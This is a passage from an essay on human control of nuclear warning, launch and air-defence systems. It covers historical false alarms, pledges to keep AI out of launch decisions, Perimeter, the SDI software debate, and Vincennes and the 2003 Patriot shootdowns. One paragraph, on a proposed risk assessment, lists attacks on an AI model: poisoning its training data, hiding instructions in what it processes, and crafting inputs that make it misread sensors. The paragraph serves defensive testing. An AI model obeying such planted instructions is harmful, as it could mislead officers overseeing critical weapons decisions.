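After officers decided on 3 June that the data were false, there was "an air of confusion" while they looked for the source. This worried Senators Hart and Goldwater, who asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of bad data. Neither Brown's assurance nor GAO's list of repairs settles that question.

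### Petrov's alarm in 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced a harder decision on 26 September 1983, while on duty at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner only weeks before, and relations with Washington were dreadful. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

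In the American cases the sensors were right and the error came in later, so anyone who looked at the sensor data could see the contradiction. In Petrov's case the sensor itself was wrong, his screens agreed with each other, and ground radars couldn't confirm or rule out the launches for several more minutes. He relied on his judgement that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and on his distrust of a new system. In later interviews he put his confidence at about fifty-fifty.

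Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to pass the warning to his superiors, who might have waited for the radars to confirm it, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war. But his decision shows that without a second source of evidence, the human safeguard was a well-informed man's guess. An officer who trusted the computer and reported an attack would have been following his instructions.

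### How much checking fits into a missile's flight

Time matters because of launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. The argument for it is that missiles in fixed silos may not survive to be fired later. The last moment to decide therefore comes some minutes before impact.

A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. According to the National Security Archive, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15. For missiles launched from submarines near the coast, an older radar network gave three to seven minutes. Suppose officers need six minutes to assess a warning, roughly as on 9 November 1979, or two minutes after the radar warning if they have already been studying satellite data. Suppose also that it takes three minutes to reach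 and brief the president, and five to send the order and launch the missiles from their silos. The two-, three- and five-minute figures are illustrative guesses.

| Minutes | Land-based missiles, satellites only | Land-based missiles, after radar confirmation | Submarine missiles, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before impact | 27 | 15 | 7 |
| Assessment | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| Reaching and briefing the president | −3 | −3 | −3 |
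| Sending the order and launching | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Left for the decision | 13 | 5 | −7 |

A president who acts on the satellite warning alone has 13 minutes to decide, and one who waits for the radars has five. In Gates's story, Brzezinski estimated three to seven. Missiles from nearby submarines would leave no time to decide, even if the assessment were instant, because briefing and launching alone take eight minutes.

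William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, had dealt with a false warning a month before the November alarm. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October, when a West Coast radar indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. He wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, and the object turned out to be part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom wrote that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

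After the June alarms, Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, recommended building forces and communications that could survive a very large attack, so that a president could respond at a time of his own choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". This would reduce the warning software's authority without changing its code, because nobody would have to act on a warning before checking it. But the president and the command system would have to survive the attack, which Odom thought doubtful in 1980.

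### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Caspar Weinberger, Brown's successor as defense secretary, asking the courts to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility backed the suit. Johnson's complaint covered any procedures for launching nuclear weapons in response to an electronic warning before anyone had conclusively confirmed that fighting had begun.

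According to the transcript of the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued at the July appeal hearing that only Congress can declare war, and that a launch on a false warning in peacetime would start one without Congress. She also argued that the president, as commander-in-chief, must use his own judgement and can't hand that power to a computer. She accepted that approval by Congress would meet her first objection, but not her second.

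John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether judges should deal with launch on warning at all, not whether it was a bad idea. He argued that the Constitution leaves military and diplomatic affairs to the president and Congress. He added that a submarine's missile might hit Washington in three minutes, and that Johnson's reading would forbid those two branches from preparing any response. One judge thought the ability to respond might itself deter an attack.

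Johnson lost in both courts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). The trial court dismissed his case in 1984 because it raised political issues that courts aren't competent to decide. In November 1985 the appeal court upheld the dismissal on the ground that there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy. Brisson had wavered at the hearing on whether the capability already existed, which probably didn't help.

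Neither court ruled on whether a president may hand the decision to a machine. The trial court's reasoning would bar any similar case, however strong its facts. The appeal court's reasoning seems to allow a suit by a plaintiff who can prove that the policy exists, but that would be extremely hard because war plans are secret.

Hart and Goldwater found that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that only they could direct any action. This record from 1980 contradicts Johnson if he meant that a computer would launch missiles by itself. A weaker version of his claim is more plausible: a president who has five minutes, and whose only information has come through computers, still makes the decision but can do very little to check them.

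### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical protection against a false warning is detecting a missile by two different physical effects, which the American forces call dual phenomenology. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects solid objects, so their errors tend to differ. Sunlight on clouds can register as a launch on an infrared satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. A falling piece of rocket can look like a missile on radar, but a satellite detects no launch because the motor is no longer burning.

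The American warning system still relies on both satellites and radars. Newer infrared satellites watch for launches, and upgraded radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain detect the missiles once they rise above the horizon. Officers compare the data from both before they tell the president how confident they are. Russia also has both satellites and radars.

The comparison takes time, because radar can't detect a distant missile until some minutes after launch. It also protects only against errors in the sensors. Both American failures occurred downstream of the sensors, and officers caught them because some sensor data reached the command posts without passing through the faulty equipment. If every feed passed through the same software, such as the AI that some planners now want in warning systems, an error there could make both kinds of sensor appear to show the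 same false attack. Hart and Goldwater recommended a similar separation among people, so that the officers who decide whether an attack is under way would not also be responsible for responding to it.

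## Pledges to keep AI out of the nuclear launch decision

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 factsheet, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, collects their statements. Israel and North Korea don't appear in it. None of the statements is a treaty, and they differ widely in which steps they reserve for people.

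### What each state has promised

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." on using nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The word "informing" is important because it extends the promise to the warnings and advice that come before a decision. But the paper never mentions AI, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adds that the State Department drafted nearly the same promise for its declaration on military AI, but that the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

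Britain had already promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording allows for AI in those systems and doesn't specify which steps count as political control.

In October 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026, with the words "in all cases". How the promise applies to "informing" the decision is unclear, because the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop describes an operator who selects targets and authorises attacks on them. Satellite readings, for example, can inform the decision, but nobody authorises them in the way an operator authorises an attack.

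Congress wrote a narrower version into section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under this policy, AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". Read literally, it protects the steps after the president has decided. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that welcomed the law, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. The word "should" also makes the policy weaker than a ban.

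China's best-known commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had wanted such a commitment for a while. In *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*, Paul Dean of the State Department calls such a promise "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior" and invites China and Russia to match it. But the presidents' statement mentions only the decision, so a state could honour it while using AI at every earlier step. The 2022 paper would at least make that harder. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 adds that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons must stay under human control, but that sentence does not single out nuclear launch.

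Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, according to an unofficial translation, but this wording does not rule out a role for software. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. In October, the Indian delegate Manish Tewari told a UN committee that humans "should" take the decision to use them, according to The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it, though this is not quite a promise about its own weapons.

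### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in NC3, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico had proposed it, and it passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution covers much more than the Biden–Xi statement, but the Assembly's resolutions on such matters don't bind its members.

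No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of Britain and the United States as well, says the three countries rejected the resolution because it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their 2022 promise, so they still accepted the principle. Their objection seems thin, since the resolution allows AI in NC3 as long as people control it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes a sharper American complaint about "centralized control over a critical technology", but it concerned a separate, broader resolution on military AI, which passed the same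 committee by 166 votes to 5.

Russia may have voted as it did because the resolution doesn't define "human control and oversight". In December 2024, Russia opposed writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law has no clear definition of them.

Some of the better criticism came from states without nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records several delegates explaining their votes at the committee stage. Switzerland voted in favour but objected that the text did not address what human control requires in the nuclear field specifically, and that it could have covered in more detail how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had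 given up much of the original text in search of agreement and that the nuclear powers still did not support the result.

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026. Before that, member states met in Geneva in June to discuss military AI, and many participants insisted that humans must make decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. These parties are the states pressing hardest for a rule, but they have no nuclear command systems to apply it to. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

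### Which steps the pledges leave open

American officers have been fairly open about what they want from AI. Most of the examples below come from TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). It reports on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers and on earlier remarks by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces.

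| Step | What the officers want from AI | What the pledges require |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and assessment | Faster handling of intelligence and of data on their own forces | Human involvement under the 2022 paper; nothing under the Biden–Xi statement |
| Planning | Options for the president in minutes | The same |
| Decision | No role in making the choice | A person decides |
| Sending the order | The fastest and safest route for the message | Positive human action in US policy; no ban on automatic routing |
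| Launch | No role stated | Positive human action in US policy |
| Maintenance | Predicting faults and planning upgrades | Nothing specific |

Cotton's planning example is the most concrete. If a president asked for something new, Cotton would like to answer that options would be ready in "a couple of minutes" instead of a couple of hours. He promised that his headquarters would never have a machine like the one that takes over the missiles in the film *WarGames*. But a program that prepares the options still has a good deal of influence, because a president in a hurry will probably choose from its list.

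Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to route orders from the president to the crews. Signals would travel along many paths, some of which an enemy might have compromised, and he said a human operator could not tell which path was safest. He also said there must be a human in the loop in case the data are corrupt. But an operator who can't judge the paths can't do much to check the program's choice.

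Routing is still one of the safer uses, provided the program only carries encrypted messages and never holds the codes needed to compose a valid one. A fault could then delay or lose an order but couldn't create one. Losing an order matters most when it is an order to stop, so a careful design would send a cancellation by every available path and leave no decision to the program.

It is unclear how much AI is already in NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo, reports that these systems already use simpler forms of AI, such as in early-warning sensors. Both may be right if they define AI differently.

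### Perimeter

Long before the current debate, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, the best-known design for launching nuclear weapons after the leaders are dead. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike destroyed Moscow and cut the usual links to the missile forces.

The hardware is well documented. Its main part was a command rocket, which carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast launch orders to missiles as it flew over the country. In a November 1984 test, a command rocket transmitted such an order and an intercontinental missile launched in response. The system entered service in 1985, and the American researcher Bruce Blair brought it to wide public attention in 1993.

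The fullest account of how the system was meant to work comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command systems. In a crisis, a senior official would switch it on. Its sensors would then monitor Soviet soil for the light, radiation, shock waves and ground tremors of nuclear explosions. If it detected signs of an explosion, it would check whether communications with the General Staff still worked. If they did not, authority to launch would pass to a few officers on duty in a deep bunker, who could send up the command rockets.

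People disagree about whether the system needs those officers. Yarynich maintained that it always did. The American journalist David Hoffman reached a similar conclusion in *The Dead Hand* (2009), which reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version. Some Russian accounts nevertheless describe an automatic mode. Yarynich's version deserves more weight because he knew the system from the inside, but no outsider has inspected the system. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Russia has not made public how it works now or whether it includes newer software.

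If Yarynich's account is right, Perimeter would satisfy most of the pledges, because it needs no machine learning, a leader turns it on, and officers launch the rockets. But the leader consents before anyone knows whether an attack will come, and the officers learn of the attack mainly from the sensors and the loss of communications. They could refuse to launch, but they would have almost no independent facts to base a refusal on.

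Yarynich also thought the system made war by mistake less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that a real attack would still bring retaliation. This is a serious argument, because the pressure to launch before the first warheads land is what makes a false warning so dangerous. But the leader would then be relying on Perimeter to be accurate, and while it was switched on, a severe accident and a communications failure might together resemble the destruction of Moscow.

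### Software upstream of the decision

Shanahan supports the launch pledges but thinks they draw attention away from a harder problem. Software far from the launch button can shape what leaders believe without their knowing it. He is especially concerned about "adjacent" systems, which serve ordinary military purposes but supply information that eventually reaches nuclear decision-makers. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more networks and sensors feed into them.

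Suppose an image-recognition program labels a convoy of trucks as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst uses a language model, a program that generates text, to summarise the week's intelligence, and the summary includes the claim that the enemy is dispersing its nuclear forces. The next day, an officer who has read the summary must assess an ambiguous satellite warning. He takes the warning more seriously than he otherwise would, and so does the president he briefs. People make every decision here, so none of the narrower pledges has been broken.

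Errors of this kind can also defeat the practice of checking one source against another. Suppose two independent sources each give a false sign of attack on one day in 1,000. Both would do so on the same day about once in a million days. If analysts used a single AI model to interpret both sources, and it misread both in the same way on one day in 10,000, false agreement would become about a hundred times more common. This would be true even if the model halved each source's individual error rate, and tests of each source alone would show only that improvement.

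One argument against these pledges is that the present system is also dangerous and AI might make it safer. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, track an adversary's forces more consistently and help inspectors monitor arms agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' memo adds that faster processing of satellite and radar data could give leaders more time. People working without modern AI have caused or believed many false alarms, including those in 1979 and 1980, so keeping AI out doesn't guarantee that a warning is right.

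This reply is strongest for maintenance and communications. Better predictions of when equipment will fail do little to change what a president believes, and more reliable links reduce the temptation to launch early for fear of losing contact with the missile crews. The reply is weaker for warning. Assessment already takes only a few minutes, so AI can save only a few minutes, and commanders might use that time to act sooner. Engineers would also have to train and test a warning model mostly on simulations, because no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack.

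The same technology can make an adversary less secure. If AI helped one state find submarines at sea or missile launchers hidden in forests, the other could no longer count on its ability to retaliate and might prefer to strike first in a crisis. Overall, Shanahan judges that the dangers of speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in launching, probably outweigh the benefits. This view allows for an AI tool as an additional check, provided officers still see the original data and have another way to interpret them.

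### A proposed risk assessment

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a standard assessment for AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) and in the upkeep of nuclear warheads. Assessors would be stricter where a failure could affect escalation or deterrence. A program that models how warheads age would therefore have to meet fewer requirements than one that interprets an attack warning.

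The first part would measure how often a model confidently produces false information. Public tests of this exist, but the memo recommends testing on data similar to what the model would process in service, some of which would be highly secret.

Another part would study people using the model under conditions as close as possible to real duty, including when they were tired, distracted or under pressure. These conditions matter because an officer who spots a machine's mistakes on a quiet morning may accept them at 3 a.m. The assessors would look for automation bias and for signs that people who were supposed to make decisions had begun only to watch the machine make them.

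To test security, specialists would attack the model and observe both the software and its operators. They might corrupt its training data, hide instructions in the material it processes, or craft inputs that make it misread a sensor. The memo calls for a range of known attacks, so a good result wouldn't show how the system would handle a new one.

Five organisations would write the guidance, including Strategic Command and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it with Strategic Command. The memo would also give that office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior officials set requirements for the nuclear forces.

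The proposal has weaknesses. It sets no pass mark, whereas designers of nuclear weapons have to meet a numerical limit on the risk of accidental detonation. Strategic Command would help to assess tools that it wants to use, although the Air Force requires independent checkers for its most sensitive nuclear software. The assessment covers only NC3 and warhead upkeep, so it would miss the image-recognition program and the intelligence summary in the example above. Shanahan's recommendations would help with this last problem. He wants a study of how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, and he wants analysts to disclose any generative AI used in an assessment that supports nuclear options.

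### Whether another state could verify a pledge

No state could currently verify another's pledge with much confidence. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle. The Federation of American Scientists warns in its memo that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons.

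Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show whether a person or a program evaluates a warning. An inspector would need to see the software, the equipment it runs on and the crews' procedures. No government is likely to allow this, since the same knowledge would help an enemy disable its forces. Even a thorough inspection would soon be out of date, because programmers could install different software the next day.

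A narrow promise about hardware would be easier for inspectors to verify. Two states could agree, for example, that no missile can launch unless a person closes a physical switch, and let inspectors examine the switch and its wiring on a sample of launchers. The inspectors would still have to establish that there was no hidden way to bypass the switch, and their inspection would not reveal anything about the advice that led the person to close it. Promises about "informing" a decision are the most valuable for preventing a mistaken launch, but also the hardest to check.

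The UN resolution asks for less, urging nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies and, without harming national security, to tell other governments voluntarily how they carry them out. States could go somewhat further by explaining which kinds of software they exclude from which steps, or by letting foreign officers watch an exercise. These measures wouldn't catch a determined cheat, but they could reduce misunderstandings. Shanahan thinks the belief that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilising even if it is false.

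Leaders have a selfish reason to keep the narrowest promise, because letting a program start a nuclear war would give away their own power. That reason is weaker for leaders who expect to die in a first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared that such a strike would kill its leaders.

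## Air and missile defence: software allowed to fire because people are too slow

Governments that want people in charge of nuclear launches have been much more willing to let software fire at incoming missiles. People are often too slow to do it, and the risk seems smaller because an interceptor that hits a missile usually kills nobody. But the software must first tell missiles from other objects. Computer scientists were already arguing in 1985 about whether anyone could trust software with missile defence.

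### Parnas's argument

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Planners of the research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), imagined weapons in orbit and on the ground that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Software would have to detect launches, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check which shots had hit.

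David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft, resigned on 28 June 1985 from the panel that advised on this software. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained that he did not object to defence work and that his reasons for resigning were technical.

He began with the difference between software and most other things engineers build. Continuous mathematics describes a steel beam well, and a slightly heavier load bends it slightly more, so engineers can test a beam at a few loads and trust it at those in between. A program moves between separate states, so it can handle one input correctly and go badly wrong on the next. Engineers can test every state only when there are few of them. A program with just 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, which would take some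 36 years to test at a million per second. Computer chips also have a huge number of states, but unlike large programs, they mostly repeat small circuits that engineers can test completely.

Programmers work around this by trial and error. They release a program when they are finding new faults slowly enough to satisfy their managers, and keep fixing it while it is in use. Parnas had seen this in the armed forces, which flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and he mentioned debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam. This approach would not work for SDI, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test the system, and a real one would be over before anyone could find and correct a fault.

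Programmers writing software to recognise a target have to assume something about how it looks and moves, but the Soviet Union could change its missiles or decoys on the day of battle. Mathematical proof wouldn't solve this, because it shows only that a program matches its specification, and the specification might be wrong. The proofs Parnas had seen also covered only programs of well under 500 lines. He had even less faith in the AI of the time, which copied the rules of human experts, because there might be no experts at telling warheads from decoys in flight.

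Backup systems didn't reassure him either. In his experience, software coped well with partial failures only when people could predict the failures from history, components failed rarely and independently, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold during an enemy attack.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident of having built working SDI software, and he didn't expect 20 more years of research to change that. He did not claim to have proved that such software was impossible.

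### The replies

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the critics were going beyond their competence to support a political cause. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of drafts filed under his initials, JMC, he replied that no law of computer science limits the size of a reliable program. Programmers, he argued, could run simulated battles harsher than any real one and use computers to check proofs that parts of the program were correct. Nobody had yet chosen SDI's sensors or weapons, so he regarded the common estimate of ten million instructions as a guess. He also thought an imperfect defence would still help deter an attack.

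The drafts offer AT&T's electronic telephone switching as a precedent. Its program was about as long as the one expected for SDI, and it worked when AT&T turned it on, without an end-to-end test. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams's 1990 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, quotes a less favourable account that designers and maintainers at AT&T's own laboratories gave Congress. They wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the telephone network. Telephone engineers can also predict their traffic fairly well, a dropped call does little harm, and nobody designs calls to fool the exchange.

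By December McCarthy was drafting a sharper reply. *Statement on SDI* (1985) accused colleagues of "wishful thinking" and argued that software had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware had, which left room to spend more on software if SDI needed it. McCarthy admitted that this was an impression from reading newspapers, and proposed a survey of large systems to find out what share of failures, delays and overspending came from software. The survey was a sensible idea, but most of those systems had been through years of testing and repair, and Parnas's complaint was that SDI could not go through the same process.

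Frederick Brooks, a computer science professor who also saw no reason why engineers couldn't build the software, asked how good it would have to be. Adams calculates that a defence stopping 99.9 percent of 10,000 warheads would let ten through, which would be terrible for ten cities but far better than no defence. Parnas replied to Brooks that people would need high confidence that the system wouldn't fail catastrophically. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, later found that nothing could ensure this the first time the system was used.

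The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, took his worries about testing more seriously than McCarthy did. It reported in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that engineers could develop adequate software within several years, provided they designed the whole system to make the programming manageable. But the contractors who showed it their plans had chosen sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an extra that would account for less than 5 percent of the cost.

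The panel preferred a decentralised design. Satellites would form "battle groups" that relied mostly on their own data and whose membership changed as the satellites orbited. Only the authority to fight and the overall picture would stay central. The panel had found that tight coordination, such as preventing two weapons from shooting at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 percent. If loosely coordinated groups could stop 50 missiles, a tightly coordinated system might stop about 60, but it would be much harder to test.

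The main attraction was testing, because the panel hoped to judge a large defence from tests of its small parts. Planners can do this with missiles. If one hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, they can estimate how a whole fleet would perform, because one missile's failure doesn't normally cause another's. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* similarly defended SDI by arguing that many small computers with separate software would be less likely to fail all at once.

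Dividing the defence into separate battle groups answers part of Parnas's argument. A fault in one group wouldn't bring down the rest, and programmers could understand each piece more easily. But if every group ran the same recognition program, a new Soviet decoy that fooled one would probably fool them all. Tests against known decoys wouldn't reveal that weakness.

The Eastport Study Group also suggested that a purely defensive force might need less human control than a nuclear strike force. Air defence crews already followed that principle.

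### How Aegis and Patriot limit the software

Aegis is the US Navy's combination of radars, computers and missiles for defending ships. Published descriptions divide its operating modes differently but cover much the same range. In the most manual modes, a person orders each engagement. In intermediate modes, the software does more of the preparation and a person approves the shot. In the most automatic modes, the software fires at any tracked object that meets preset conditions unless someone stops it.

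The crew sets those conditions in advance, using measures such as speed, height, distance and direction. A captain might allow automatic fire only at fast, low objects approaching the ship from one side, and only while an attack seems likely. This limits the software quite tightly, as long as the radar data are accurate and the rule doesn't also fit something harmless.

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on air and missile defence for the Army for more than 35 years, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop. Automatic mode puts the operator on the loop, with few chances to influence what the system does. The crew can still abort a missile in flight.

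Patriot's software also sorts tracks into types of aircraft and missile. MIT Technology Review reports that the crew sees these labels as icons on a screen. The rules of engagement depend on the label. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were not assigned to fight aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. If the software labelled a friendly jet as an anti-radiation missile, the rules could therefore allow the crew to shoot it down.

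A contractor's engineer told Hawley that his company had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Little else at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead, and a nuclear war would have justified almost any risk. Patriot works much lower, among friendly jets and airliners. Early studies involving Hawley suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army brought Patriot into service in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode.

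### When approval stops being possible

The time a person has to approve a shot depends on how much time the machines need. For an intercontinental missile, the Eastport Study Group gives several minutes for the boost phase, while the motors burn, and 20 to 30 minutes for the coast through space. The last phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, may take as little as 40 seconds. Warheads are easiest to tell from light decoys in this phase because the air slows the decoys down.

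Suppose that in this last phase the radar and software need 8 seconds to pick out a warhead, the launcher needs 2, the interceptor flies for 15, and it must hit at least 5 seconds before the warhead would land. These four figures are only illustrative. The time left for a person is

40 − 8 − 2 − 15 − 5 = 10 seconds.

An operator who needs 6 seconds to read the display and approve the shot can deal with one warhead. If two appear together, the approvals take 12 seconds and the second approval comes too late. More operators could solve that problem, up to a point. But if the software needs 13 seconds instead of 8 to pick out the warhead, only 5 seconds remain, and no operator can approve a shot in time.

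A commander could consent earlier, while the warheads are still in space, by authorising fire at anything that arrives in a certain area during the next half hour. That is a real decision, but it covers a class of targets, and the software then determines what belongs to the class. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles calls for this sort of automation, and warns that crews who trust the system too little could also lose the battle.

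### USS Vincennes, 1988

Human approval didn't prevent the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with Aegis, from shooting down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The official investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the plane was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that the plane was flying at a fighter's speed and descending, possibly to attack. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which hit the plane 9 miles away.

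Some of the crew also thought they had identified the type of aircraft. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show the plane continuously sending a Mode III code, which airliners use. People in the ship's control room reported a military Mode II signal, with a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Another American warship, the USS Sides, recorded the same flight path and Mode III signal as the tapes. Its crew judged the plane non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the Vincennes fired.

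Time's *blaming men not machines* reported that the leaked findings blamed the sailors, who had misread the radar data under the pressure of combat and passed faulty information to Rogers. In memoranda accompanying the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), senior officials approved the findings with some changes and ordered an administrative censure withdrawn.

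I'd be too simple to leave it there.

A display can show correct numbers and still fail if trained people can't take them in during a fight. Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that researchers had widely discussed the Vincennes case as a problem of people working with automated systems, but he found no mention of it in the Army's studies of how soldiers would use Patriot.

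### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews trusted data that were wrong. Their trust went back to the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because people couldn't keep up with the steps of an interception. Hawley recalls that the Army came out of that war "very full of itself" about Patriot. But the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that later analyses, including some for Congress, concluded that Patriot might have missed every Scud it targeted.

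The first aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 was a British Tornado. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. Hawley estimates that the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, though another estimate is about a minute. Even a minute would have helped little without a second source of information about the track.

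Commanders then wanted people to check again before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. When a ballistic missile appeared on the display, the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The first launcher to become ready fired. According to Hawley, the director had only meant to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

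Radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track, and when the interceptor switched on its seeker to find the target, it detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery's radar for an enemy missile system and fired on the battery.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did, although the missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, didn't break up in flight.

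American units shot down friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so that was one shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, a system can identify almost every aircraft correctly and still fire a worrying share of its shots at friendly aircraft. Such a system would look excellent in a test that measured only the overall error rate.

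The Defense Science Board named three main shortfalls. The coded query for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air defence systems shared data poorly, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that a July 2003 Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and making every effort to avoid batteries that fired on their own authority.

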